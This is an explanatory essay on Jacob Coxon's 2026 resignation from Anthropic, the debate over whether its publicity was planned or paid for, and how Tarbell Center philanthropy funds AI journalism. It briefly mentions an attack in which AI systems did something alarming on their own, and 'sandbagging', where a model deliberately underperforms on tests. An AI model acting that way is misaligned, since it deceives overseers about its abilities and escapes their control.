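Amodei responded to Coxon by name, and Coxon may well have affected the timing of the essay, but its position was older. Amodei had signed the July letter, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed it, and Pachocki had called for a slowdown two days before Coxon said anything. The speed of the endorsements suggests that some of the chief executives had talked beforehand, though that is a guess.

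### What the view count measures

X counts a view whenever a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not they read it. Someone who sees the post on a phone and later on a laptop counts twice, so Coxon's post had fewer viewers than views, but outsiders can't work out how many fewer. X also counts views separately for each post in a thread. The figures in the press are for the post announcing the resignation, so they don't show how many people reached the argument about Anthropic's reasons.

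Axios reported over 115 million views on 9 September. By the 13th, paddo put the count at 169 million, and the highest figure in the press is the Stanford Review's 175 million. So roughly two thirds of the views came in the first day, and nearly all came within five days.

View counts are more useful for comparing one post with another. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar message and got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and got about one million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference largely to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey disliked their rapid construction, and 77% worried about electricity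 prices. On this account, Coxon's warning reached people who already resented the AI industry for other reasons.

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" that Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A cascade can start almost by accident, depending on which large account shares a post first, and it spreads true claims as readily as false ones. The two explanations are compatible, and the Hugging Face attack surely helped too, since it gave people a recent example of AI systems doing something alarming on their own.

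The post also spread far outside the safety community and drew concern from people who seem to agree on little else. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* lists the billionaire investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the writer Alex Berenson and the left-wing broadcaster Krystal Ball among those who responded with concern.

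### Was the release planned?

Suspicions that the resignation was staged appeared within a day. On 9 September Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, called the thread the likely start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. The Stanford Review later made the fullest case, describing a "premeditated media run" by the effective altruism network. It cited the 18 minutes between the interview and the thread, the new and empty account, and the early reposts by Calvin and Kokotajlo.

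The release was certainly planned. Coxon must have spoken to the *Journal* before he posted, because a newspaper needs time to interview a stranger and check his story. This is ordinary practice. It works like the embargoes that organisers of open letters use, except that a story offered to only one outlet is called an exclusive. Before publication, the reporter confirms who the source is and asks the company for comment. The source gets a careful article at the moment of the announcement instead of a rushed one the next day. AI companies release their own models in much the same way.

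Coxon had an extra reason to coordinate with the *Journal*, because a week-old account with no followers, claiming to belong to an Anthropic researcher who thinks everyone may die, looks like a hoax. The *Journal* article, already online, made it believable. The terms he and the paper agreed on are not public, but the article appeared shortly before the thread, which is about what one would expect if they had fixed a time and one of them was slightly early or late.

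Few people would come across an account with no followers by chance, so the three advocates who reposted Coxon early either followed the news from the *Journal* or were told to look. Coxon's own account suggests the latter. He told the *Washington Post* that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help amplify the post, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). In the *Journal* profile, he said he had decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who, the profile adds, quickly amplified him. The reposts are good evidence that Coxon knew people in the movement and asked for help, but they do little to show that the resignation was the movement's idea.

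### Did anyone direct it or pay for it?

The most serious evidence came on 24 September, when Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon. It cited two people with knowledge of the arrangement and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. DEY. represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Neither Coxon nor the firm responded to requests for comment, and the firm does not publicly list him as a client.

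If the report is accurate, "Not at all" was a false answer. Baier had asked whether third parties were involved in any part of Coxon's going public, and a firm was arranging his interviews that same day. Even without the report, the answer was too strong, because Coxon had by his own account taken advice from the safety community and organised a group chat. His statement to the *Post*, that he had worked with no organisation to promote the announcement before posting, was narrower, and an email from the day after doesn't contradict it.

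One detail might undermine what Coxon told the *Post*. According to RedState's summary, DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. This would mean that the firm knew of the resignation before the public did. It could have learned from one of the people Coxon had asked for advice or from Coxon himself, and only the second would undermine his account. Either way, an organisation that wants AI development halted had prepared to make use of his resignation.

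That still doesn't show that anyone directed him. DEY.'s client list also only partly supports the theory of a single network, because it includes Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher and one of the sharpest critics of effective altruism and its talk of extinction. The most useful missing fact is who, if anyone, paid the firm for its work with Coxon. If an advocacy group paid, it was subsidising his media tour, and he should have said so when Baier asked.

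The other financial evidence is thin. Townhall reports that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The scholarship connects him to the movement's money before he worked at an AI company, but it came four years before the resignation, and he spent most of the time in between helping to build the models that the movement fears. Nadeau's repost shows only that a grantmaker liked the thread, which is unsurprising.

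Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long rejected predictions of doom, makes the critics' case more carefully than most in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt but objects to the popular story of a programmer who took a fresh look at his work one day and was horrified. He rightly points out that Coxon held these views, and knew people who shared them, before he joined either company. But Goertzel also portrays Coxon as a doomer who "invades Big Tech" and then picks his moment, which fits less well with the fact that a friend couldn't persuade Coxon to stop working on pretraining.

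Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, rejects the whole theory, arguing that no astroturf campaign can get 100 million views in a day. If one could, it says, the industry would already have bought itself a better image. This is a good argument against the idea that money produced the reach, but a small organised push could still have started posts spreading, which then continued without further help.

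Safety advocates were also on X when Leike resigned in 2024 and Sharma in February 2026, and they had good reason to promote both resignations. Leike's post did not reach an enormous audience, so their support alone can't explain why Coxon's did. DEY.'s bookings can't explain much of the reach either, because the post already had 115 million views on the day the firm was trying to arrange interviews. The bookings may explain why Coxon was on television so much that week.

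### Were his claims true?

Who booked the interviews has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that Pirate Wires did not dispute Coxon's warnings. Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. His warnings are hard to check because, without documents, the only evidence is people's statements.

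Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe has the best support. Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names while working for the company he was criticising, though they confirmed a little less than he wrote. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which most readers would take to mean about 2030, while Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years, which runs to 2036. Both men work on safety, so they are presumably more worried than the average employee.

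His claim that executives sound calmer in public than in private is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it. It also conflicts slightly with his remark to Axios that serious leaders in the industry are "on record" about the potential for extinction.

"Neither company is acting responsibly" is a judgement, and Coxon's own evidence for it is mixed. He told the *Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere and told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety. He objects to its taking part in the race at all. People who think a careful company in the lead is better than a careless one will disagree with him while accepting every fact in the thread, as Hubinger apparently does.

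Nobody can verify that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate by someone who knows the systems well, but no experiment or track record supports it. The size of the audience doesn't make the estimate more reliable, since Leike and Sharma gave much the same warning to far fewer people.

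## How philanthropic money pays for AI reporting

Coxon's story reached the public through the *Wall Street Journal*, which had the staff to check it. Many newsrooms lack that staff, and since 2022 donors who worry about AI have been paying for some of the reporters these newsrooms need. They do this mainly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Cillian Crosson founded that year after going through Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities.

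Donors fund the centre, which trains reporters and pays their salaries while they work at newsrooms such as *Time* or Bloomberg. The newsroom provides a desk, editors and readers. The centre also makes grants for single stories and, since October 2026, has made them for whole reporting teams.

### The donors

*Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in the charity platform Manifund's database of AI safety grants, lists just under $26 million in funding for the centre since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million of that, or 89%. Jaan Tallinn gave $2.1 million, the EA Infrastructure Fund about $593,000 and the Future of Life Institute $150,000.

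The total is approximate. It still counts $28,650 that the centre returned in September 2026 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who used to run Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. It omits some smaller donors listed in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Much of the total comes from five grants by Coefficient Giving. The first, made when the foundation was called Open Philanthropy, was $575,000 to Training for Good, another charity that Crosson had co-founded. The foundation later raised that grant to $999,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, which copies the foundation's records. If Manifund's total is right, the other four grants average about $5.5 million each.

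Critics can point to the funders' own descriptions of these grants. Open Philanthropy classed its first one under growing "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", which is an odd category for journalism. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) gives the grant's purpose as reporting on "current & future harms from AI", with no mention of benefits. But investigative reporters usually look for harm, and a grant description is not an instruction to a reporter. The centre says it keeps an editorial firewall, a rule that funders have no say in what the journalists they fund report or conclude.

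### Why the centre thinks reporters need help

In a 2025 appeal, the Tarbell Center gave donors three reasons to fund AI reporting. The first was that most news outlets lack a reliable income, so expensive investigations don't get done. The second was that technology desks are short of staff and spend their time on model releases and funding rounds, leaving little for slower subjects such as Chinese AI policy. The third was that many journalists doubt that transformative AI (AI that would drastically change society) could arrive within 20 years or pose large-scale risks. The centre blamed this partly on how few of them had looked closely at the evidence.

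A lack of money and staff would justify paying for reporters on any neglected beat. But when the centre complains about doubt in its own fundraising, it treats a common opinion among journalists as a mistake to correct. That is the best evidence critics have for calling the programme persuasion. A defender could answer that a medical reporter who had never read a clinical trial would need training too, and that people who study the evidence on AI may still be sceptical afterwards. The strength of that answer depends on whether the training presents the sceptics' arguments fairly.

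Some evidence supports the claim that newsrooms are poor. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a Tarbell fellow, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The claim that AI lacks reporters is weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a November 2025 review that Manifund reproduces, wasn't sure that people who want to cover AI need fellowships, since there was already "a lot more tech reporting and more every day". After the autumn of 2026, it would be hard to argue that the press neglects AI.

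Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell because its reporters had often read his research before calling and made far fewer factual errors than he was used to. He added that by "better" reporting he didn't mean reporting that agreed with him. He still has a stake in the matter, since these reporters write about his field.

The centre wants AI to be treated at least as urgently as climate change, and every major newsroom to have a team that understands the large-scale risks. It aims to have supported 10,000 high-quality stories at major outlets by 2030. An earlier target was 1,000 by 2029.

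### The fellowship

The year-long fellowship is the centre's oldest programme. Fellows first take a full-time remote course on AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments. The course ends with a week in person. Fellows then report for a newsroom from September to May, and some stay for a second year. Applicants do a work test and an interview with the centre before any newsroom interviews them, so the centre largely decides which applicants editors meet.

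Pay for Tarbell fellows has risen quickly. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, the class that starts in June 2027 will earn between $75,000 and $120,000, depending on experience and city. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years in the profession, will earn $115,000 to $135,000. In 2025, early-career fellows earned at most $70,000. The programme has also grown, from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and the centre planned for 20 in 2026.

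The centre counted 25 placements by the autumn of 2025, at outlets including the *Guardian*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *South China Morning Post*. *Time* had taken four fellows by that December, according to Tani's (2025) Semafor article, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. CBS News has since hosted fellows, and the centre now also lists NPR, *USA Today*, CNBC and *Science* as partners. Editors at the host outlet direct the work, but OpenAI complained about who had paid for one fellow's NBC News story. Semafor took a fellow in 2025 and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing anything the fellow wrote.

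A fellow gives an outlet a reporter on a major technology story at someone else's expense, so it is hard to know how much coverage the money adds. If NBC News would have hired an AI reporter anyway, the centre's funding saved NBC money without adding any stories.

A better test is what happens when the subsidy ends. The centre says that 42% of its full-time alumni have gone on to journalism jobs at leading outlets, but its classes are so small that this is a handful of people. The other 58% include freelancers, people who left journalism and fellows whose second year the centre is also funding, so the subsidy hasn't yet ended for that last group. The clearest successes are fellows whose host outlets start paying them. The newsletter Understanding AI put its fellow on its own payroll when the centre's support ran out, and told subscribers in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*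 that their money now covered the salary.

### Grants for single stories, and time for senior writers

Freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world can apply to the Tarbell Center for $1,000 to $20,000 toward a particular piece of reporting. The money can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's own time. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026), published on a site for business journalists, announced the June 2026 round of grants for work in six areas, including frontier AI companies, military uses and the effect of AI on jobs. A panel of judges scores the applications, and the centre's staff decide when the judges disagree.

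The centre had funded more than 25 projects by the autumn of 2025. The examples it chose to show donors were more varied than its critics would expect. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism and *Politico* published an investigation into how the American defence company Anduril was courting the British government. *MIT Technology Review* ran a series on AI's demand for energy. *Le Monde* published a piece explaining how to evaluate the safety of AI models, the only one of the three to deal directly with a central concern of the safety movement.

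Residencies give established writers money and several months to learn about AI or work on a long project. Three people had held one by 2025. One reports on AI in China, another spent six months on research before becoming an editor at Bloomberg, and the third's residency turned into the newsletter *Transformer*. The centre wants eight residents a year by 2027.

### Ten million dollars for newsrooms

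In October 2026 the Tarbell Center moved from paying individuals to paying institutions. It had planned a $500,000 pilot for the year, but *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that it would commit $10 million by the end of 2027. Grants will normally run from $50,000 to $500,000, though selected projects may receive multimillion-dollar awards. Newsrooms can use the money for investigative units, AI desks or new shows. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists priorities that include lobbying and campaign finance, AI incidents, labour markets and "AI's transformative potential".

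*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) compares the fund with about $400,000 that the centre had committed over the previous four years. This comparison exaggerates the growth. Sixteen fellows on up to $70,000 each could cost over $1 million in one year, so the $400,000 can't include their salaries. It looks low even for reporting grants, since the centre budgeted $350,000 for those in 2025 alone. The fund is still a large expansion, but the centre's earlier spending was already in the millions.

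The first two grants both involve NPR, the American public radio network. One gives its Power and Influence team $250,000 to cover how AI intersects with politics and money. The other gives $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a free, twice-weekly video podcast that began in October. It is by Kevin Roose, formerly of *The New York Times*, and Casey Newton, who founded the newsletter Platformer. They used to host the *Times* podcast *Hard Fork*. NPR (2026) plans to offer the new show to its member radio stations in early 2027. If the grant covers one year, it comes to about $4,600 an episode.

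When NPR announced the show, Roose said that most AI coverage "is either cheerleading or doomsaying". In a segment that NPR (2026) broadcast after the November midterms, he and Newton discussed how voters' hostility to data centres would affect AI companies. They thought it would have little effect before 2028, because companies had already built much of the capacity due in 2027, and they joked about housing trillionaires in space. They did not preach about extinction, though one segment is a tiny sample.

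Newton had worked with the centre before, through Platformer, and Roose told Semafor that it had not interfered with editorial decisions then. His account is some reassurance, but he was vouching for an organisation that had just given his show $480,000. A grant like this also differs from a fellowship, because a fellow leaves after a year or two and has editors who don't depend on the centre, while a show that wants its grant renewed has to ask the centre again.

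### What $7,600 a story means

The Dossier, a conservative newsletter, says in *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* that the centre pays journalists an average of more than $7,600 "for every single article it bankrolls". It attributes the figure to the centre's "own public accounting" but does not show the calculation.

The $7,600 average is probably the money spent on reporting grants divided by the number of stories they produced. That average is plausible for grants of $1,000 to $20,000, and it would mean the 2025 grants budget paid for 46 stories. If so, the figure leaves out the fellowship, which probably produces most of the stories. A fellow on $75,000 who files one story a week for nine months writes about 39, at roughly $1,900 each. One on $120,000 who files once a month writes nine, at more than $13,000 each. These estimates differ sevenfold, and neither includes the cost of training or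 the centre's own staff.

The Dossier also treats a grant as a fee for an article. Some of the money may go on travel or documents, and one project can appear in two outlets, as the Anduril investigation did. The average cost per story also leaves out the publisher's spending on editing and legal checks. A high cost per story is not evidence of bias, since an investigation takes more work than rewriting a press release and so costs more. The Dossier makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on these figures, that whoever chooses which pitches to fund has influence before the writing begins.

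At $7,600 each, the centre's target of 10,000 stories would cost $76 million, about three times its total funding to date. The fellowship couldn't reach the target alone, since 20 fellows filing every week would write about 780 stories a year, or 3,900 in five years. The centre would need whole teams producing AI stories all year, which may be one reason it has started to pay for such teams. The target is also a crude measure of success, because it counts stories that outlets would have run anyway and stories that hardly anyone reads.

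### How unusual is this?

Foundations often pay for reporting on subjects they care about. Open Philanthropy did this for another of its causes, factory farming, well before the Tarbell Center existed. According to Longterm Wiki's *theguardian.org*, it gave money in 2017 and 2020 for the *Guardian* to report on the subject, on condition that the paper label the stories and that the foundation have no editorial control. The Sloan Foundation helps pay for NPR's economics coverage (Sloan Foundation, *National Public Radio, Inc*, 2026). MacArthur Foundation's *National Public Radio* describes an award to NPR for coverage of race, inclusion and social justice.

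| Funder | Recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | NPR | Race and social justice | $1,500,000 over three years from 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | The Argument | Economic growth and "abundance" | $1,000,000 in 2025 |
| Sloan Foundation | NPR | Economics | $975,000 in 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy | theguardian.org | Factory farming | $900,000 over two years from 2020 |
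| Tarbell Center | *Machine Gods* | AI | $480,000 in 2026 |
| Tarbell Center | NPR | AI, politics and money | $250,000 in 2026 |
| McGovern Foundation | KQED | Effects of climate change | $200,000 |

Climate reporting is the closest parallel, and the one the Tarbell Center itself chose. The Associated Press took more than $8 million from several foundations in 2022 to expand its climate coverage. The grant to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, pays for investigations meant to "inform and inspire action", according to McGovern Foundation's *Foundation awards $9.7M to democratize data and harness the power of AI*. That purpose is more openly campaigning than anything in the Tarbell Center's rules for its grantees. Some of the centre's donors also fund groups that lobby on AI, just as the Hewlett Foundation, one of the AP's donors, also funds climate advocates. The main difference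 is that climate funders can point to a broad scientific consensus that the danger is real, while AI researchers still disagree widely about the risk of extinction.

Effective altruism influenced journalism before the Tarbell Center existed. Vox started its section Future Perfect in 2018, with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, to cover the world's problems through the lens of effective altruism, and the section covered AI risk from early on. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's family foundation awarded it a grant for a reporting project, but Vox put the project on hold when his business collapsed. Vox used the same model again in December 2025, when it announced a section on economic growth that the billionaire John Arnold's foundation funds entirely. Radio Free (2025) attacked this arrangement from the left as a way to promote Silicon Valley's political priorities. Critics on the right make much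 the same complaint about AI safety money.

The Argument, a centre-left magazine that started in 2025, shows how hard it can be to trace a donor's influence. Open Philanthropy gave it $1 million for journalism on growth and progress, with no mention of AI. The magazine has since run pieces such as "We need to be able to sue AI companies" and a favourable review of a book about AI destroying humanity, which the Washington Examiner presents as a pattern. But the grant was a quarter of the magazine's $4 million in launch funding. Other backers included Arnold's philanthropy and the Stripe founder Patrick Collison, according to the entry on The Argument at InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center. A magazine that covers technology and published about five articles a week in 2025 would have written about AI whoever paid. At that rate, if the launch money had to last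 two years, each article would cost about $7,700, almost exactly the price that The Dossier treated as a scandal.

Philanthropies also fund AI reporting that takes a different view of the risks. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, gives each of nine reporters up to $25,000 to investigate surveillance, government algorithms and the physical infrastructure behind AI. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), the center complains that big technology companies are "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". It received another $500,000 for AI reporting from a group of foundations, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The fellowship programme is much smaller than the Tarbell Center's. Its nine grants total at most $225,000, less than the Tarbell Center will pay two of its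 best-paid senior fellows.

AI companies also fund newsrooms, but mainly to help them use AI. OpenAI and Microsoft put $10 million, half in cash and half in software credits, into a programme that the Lenfest Institute launched in October 2024 to help American newspapers experiment with the technology. *The Seattle Times* takes part in the programme and is also one of the Tarbell Center's partner newsrooms.

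## Whether the funding biases the coverage

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk. According to Futurism, the founder of one of them, The Midas Project, said that OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to. The NBC reporter was a Tarbell fellow whose salary was paid by the Tarbell Center.

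OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story, not about its content. One of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, is also a Tarbell donor. NBC then quietly added a note to the article disclosing the connection.

OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint for Semafor that December. Cillian Crosson, the Tarbell Center's director, said it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings, and that the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Naina Bajekal, who runs communications for Coefficient Giving, said the foundation had "no involvement in coverage decisions". An executive at an outlet that had worked with the centre thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

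Crosson is right that the funding doesn't make the subpoenas less real. But OpenAI's complaint was also reasonable, because readers should know when a group in a story helps pay the person writing it. NBC evidently agreed, since it changed the article.

The institute has given only about 0.6% of the centre's money, according to Manifund's database. The larger connection is Jaan Tallinn, a member of the institute's board, who has given the centre $2.1 million. Of that, $807,000 came in September 2026, long after the story. As the Washington Examiner describes it, NBC's note covered only the institute's own funding. A complete disclosure would have been harder to write and probably harder to follow.

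### Which outlets tell their readers

The Tarbell Center names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support, according to Abu-Fadel. Newsrooms' disclosure practices vary because the center does not require disclosure.

Stories that the centre supports with a grant often end with a line disclosing the grant, as even The Dossier, one of its harshest critics, acknowledges. Funding for fellows is harder to spot because their bylines look like those of any other staff reporter. The newsletter Understanding AI told its subscribers who had been paying its reporter and the date that changed. NBC added a disclosure only after a company complained.

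In March 2026 *Time* ran a cover story by Billy Perrigo and Harry Booth on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Breaker, a newsletter about the media business, thought the article flattered Anthropic and objected that it left out Booth's Tarbell Center fellowship. The centre's *$200k in 1:1 matched funding to support reporting on AI* advertised Booth to donors as one of its placements at *Time*. *Time*'s author page, *Harry Booth*, describes Booth only as a reporter in its London bureau. How much the omission matters depends on who was paying Booth in March 2026. If the centre was still paying, *Time* should have said so in the article. If *Time* had taken over the salary, the fellowship was more like a previous job, which newspapers rarely mention.

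A disclosure line also does little for a reader who has never heard of the Tarbell Center. NBC's note was more useful than the standard line because it named the donor that appeared in the story.

*Transformer*, the centre's own newsletter, has stricter rules. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) commits it to disclosing the relationship whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company. Friendships don't need to be disclosed, however, which is a real gap in a field where so many people know one another. The newsletter is also open about its view that transformative AI may be close enough, and dangerous enough, to take seriously. Its readers can allow for that, whereas someone reading a fellow's story on the NBC website has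 no reason to wonder what the organisation paying the fellow believes.

The American Press Institute advises newsrooms to have a review process for money tied to a particular beat, especially if the funder has an interest in related policy. The centre's funding fits that description, since Coefficient Giving and Tallinn also fund groups that want AI laws. The same problem arises outside AI. The Outrider Foundation supports the work of a CNN reporter who covers nuclear threats, and the Washington Free Beacon's *Anti-Nuke Charity Pays for CNN Reporter on Nuke Beat* makes much the same complaint about that arrangement. CNN announced the funding when it hired the reporter and said it kept full editorial control.

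Guidance for the funders is newer. In November 2026 the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, published a conflict-of-interest policy that foundations can adapt, because their donors and board members often have close ties to organisations that the newsrooms cover. Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders* stresses that such ties are not wrong in themselves. Tallinn's seat on the institute's board is a good example of the ties the policy addresses.

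### What the firewall blocks

Crosson describes two firewalls, one that keeps donors out of the centre's work and one that keeps the centre out of the newsrooms it supports. If both hold, Tallinn can't order a story about OpenAI, and nobody at the centre can soften one about Anthropic. Other programmes that pay reporters have similar rules. For example, Report for America's *Fundraising Guidelines* leave all publishing decisions to the host newsroom.

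The firewall between the centre and the newsrooms seems to work. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and the parent company of The Verge told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. No critic has produced an instruction from the centre to a reporter, and The Dossier concedes that there is no such memo.

It is harder to be confident about the firewall between the donors and the centre, because a single foundation, Coefficient Giving, provides 89% of the money, and no rule can make the centre's staff forget that. They did return their Manifund donations on principle and stop raising funds there after the platform hired Caroline Ellison, but those donations were only about 0.1% of what the centre has received. The centre could lose most of its funding if it stood up to Coefficient Giving.

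Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, objects that choosing the fellowship's recipients is already a form of influence. The Dossier makes the same objection to the grants. Funding can bias coverage in this way even if funders give no instructions. It can affect which topics get covered, who covers them, what those people learn beforehand and what they decide not to write.

#### Topics

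The centre influences topics most visibly through its grants. The six subjects Roush listed for the June 2026 round include holding frontier AI companies to account, AI policy and AI in China. None of the six is about what AI does well. A freelancer with a story about a hospital that uses AI to catch cancers earlier would have to pitch it as an "explainer".

GFMD, an international network for media development, advertised a grant round that appears to be the centre's from autumn 2025, since the size of the grants matches. The suggested stories included new AI abilities such as "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, a common worry in the safety movement. But another suggestion was to compare benchmark scores with how useful AI is in practice, a common subject among people who think AI is overrated.

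The $10 million fund that the centre announced in October 2026 seems more lopsided. One of its priorities is how frontier AI companies and "aligned political groups" influence American politics and regulation. Safety groups also lobby, some with money from the centre's own donors, but the priority's wording doesn't direct reporters to them. NPR's reporters are still free to use their $250,000 to cover these groups, and whether they do will be a fair test of the funding's effect on coverage.

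Fellows are less exposed to this kind of influence, because editors at the host outlet give out the assignments.

#### People

The centre states on its website, which the Washington Examiner quoted, that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Its wording was slightly different on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where the call for the class that started in 2025 described ideal applicants as concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* instead described them as "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". It kept an argument that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which is a campaigner's reason for wanting more journalists.

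This is the critics' best evidence. A thoughtful sceptic would qualify under the newer wording but would probably have been put off by the older wording. It isn't clear whether the centre changed whom it picks or only how it describes them. Newsrooms can turn down the finalists the centre sends them, which limits the damage.

The effect of selecting reporters for their beliefs also outlasts the funding, because a reporter who sincerely believes that AI might kill everyone will still believe it after the fellowship ends.

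#### Training and sources

The centre's course for fellows ends with a week of speakers and networking events. Reporters on a deadline call people they know, so the guest list may affect coverage more than the lectures do. If most of the experts a fellow has met think extinction is a serious possibility, the fellow's articles will tend to quote people who think so, even if every quotation is accurate and every editor does the job properly.

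How balanced the training is depends mostly on how many of its speakers think the risks are exaggerated.

#### Self-censorship

The centre can fund fellows for a second year at their newsroom, and the field they hope to work in afterwards is small. A fellow might therefore put off investigating Coefficient Giving even if nobody threatens them.

Newsrooms could make the same calculation, though Semafor clearly didn't. It took a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and later published the most damaging article about the fellowship. Tani also asked a leading thinker on media ethics in nonprofits for an opinion of the arrangement, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved. Declining was honest, but it left the debate without one of the people best qualified to judge the arrangement.

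The risk is greater with the centre's new, larger grants. Casey Newton, whose podcast *Machine Gods* received $480,000, had earlier judged the centre's reporting grants, according to Creative Writing News. There is no sign that Newton had any say over the podcast's grant. But a journalist who has judged an organisation's grants and then received one would find it awkward to investigate that organisation.

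### What the fellows have written

The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It gave no counts and didn't compare the articles with other AI reporters' work from the time. Its examples also fit poorly with the idea that the funding biases the coverage. They include chatbots that may encourage eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating in schools, bigoted AI models and the energy that data centres use. Effective altruists spend little of their time on most of these. Many are concerns of a rival camp of AI critics, who think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Any technology desk in 2025 would have run such stories because bad news attracts readers, as the Examiner itself points out.

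The Examiner did find positive stories. The fellow at the *South China Morning Post* wrote about a Chinese company whose researchers had become more efficient with AI, and a few days later about a study suggesting that flattering chatbots could harm people's mental health. That mix seems normal for a reporter covering AI.

Booth's author page gives a similar impression. It lists 15 stories from October 2025 to July 2026, and about five are on AI safety or AI's harms, including one on safety rankings in which no company earned an A. The rest include interviews with the chief executive of AT&T and the co-founder of Wikipedia, and a piece on nuclear fusion. On the day *Time* published the Anthropic cover story, it also published Booth's full interview with the Pentagon official on the other side of the dispute. These stories don't read like a campaign, though 15 stories by one reporter are too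 few to settle whether the funding biases the coverage.

Tani, who is sceptical of the arrangement, says that fellows have produced real scoops and have criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. The stories about Anthropic are some evidence of independence, because Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of the centre's money, was an early investor in the company. They are weaker evidence of independence from the safety movement, because many people in it think Anthropic is reckless and a fellow can please them by attacking the company. A tough investigation of Coefficient Giving, or of a safety group that it funds, would be much better evidence. Neither Tani nor the Examiner mentions one, and Crosson didn't cite one in reply.

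Marius Hobbhahn, the safety researcher who vouched for the fellows' accuracy when he recommended a donation, also said that they often asked critical questions and really tried to understand the limitations of his work. This is evidence against bias, because a reporter who wanted to promote AI risk would have gone easier on him. But he can only judge the stories about his own field, and even if those stories are careful, there could still be too many that quote people like him.

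Tani mainly worries about how the arrangement looks. He argues that trust in the media is at a record low, so editors should think twice before taking reporters from an organisation with a point of view on one of the biggest stories in the world. This concern remains even if the stories are good. OpenAI could respond to an embarrassing report about its subpoenas by pointing out who paid the reporter's salary, which it could not have done if NBC had paid.

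### A test that would settle more

A convincing study would compare funded and unfunded reporters who cover AI for the same outlet over the same months. They would need to share an outlet because the *Guardian* and Bloomberg would cover AI differently regardless of funding. Researchers would collect everything the reporters published and remove the bylines. Readers would then record each story's subject, whom it quoted, how it treated each company and whether it mentioned extinction. Outside experts could check a sample for errors.

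Nobody seems to have compared funded coverage with unfunded coverage. The Examiner's review looked only at funded coverage, and the centre has published testimonials and lists of stories instead.

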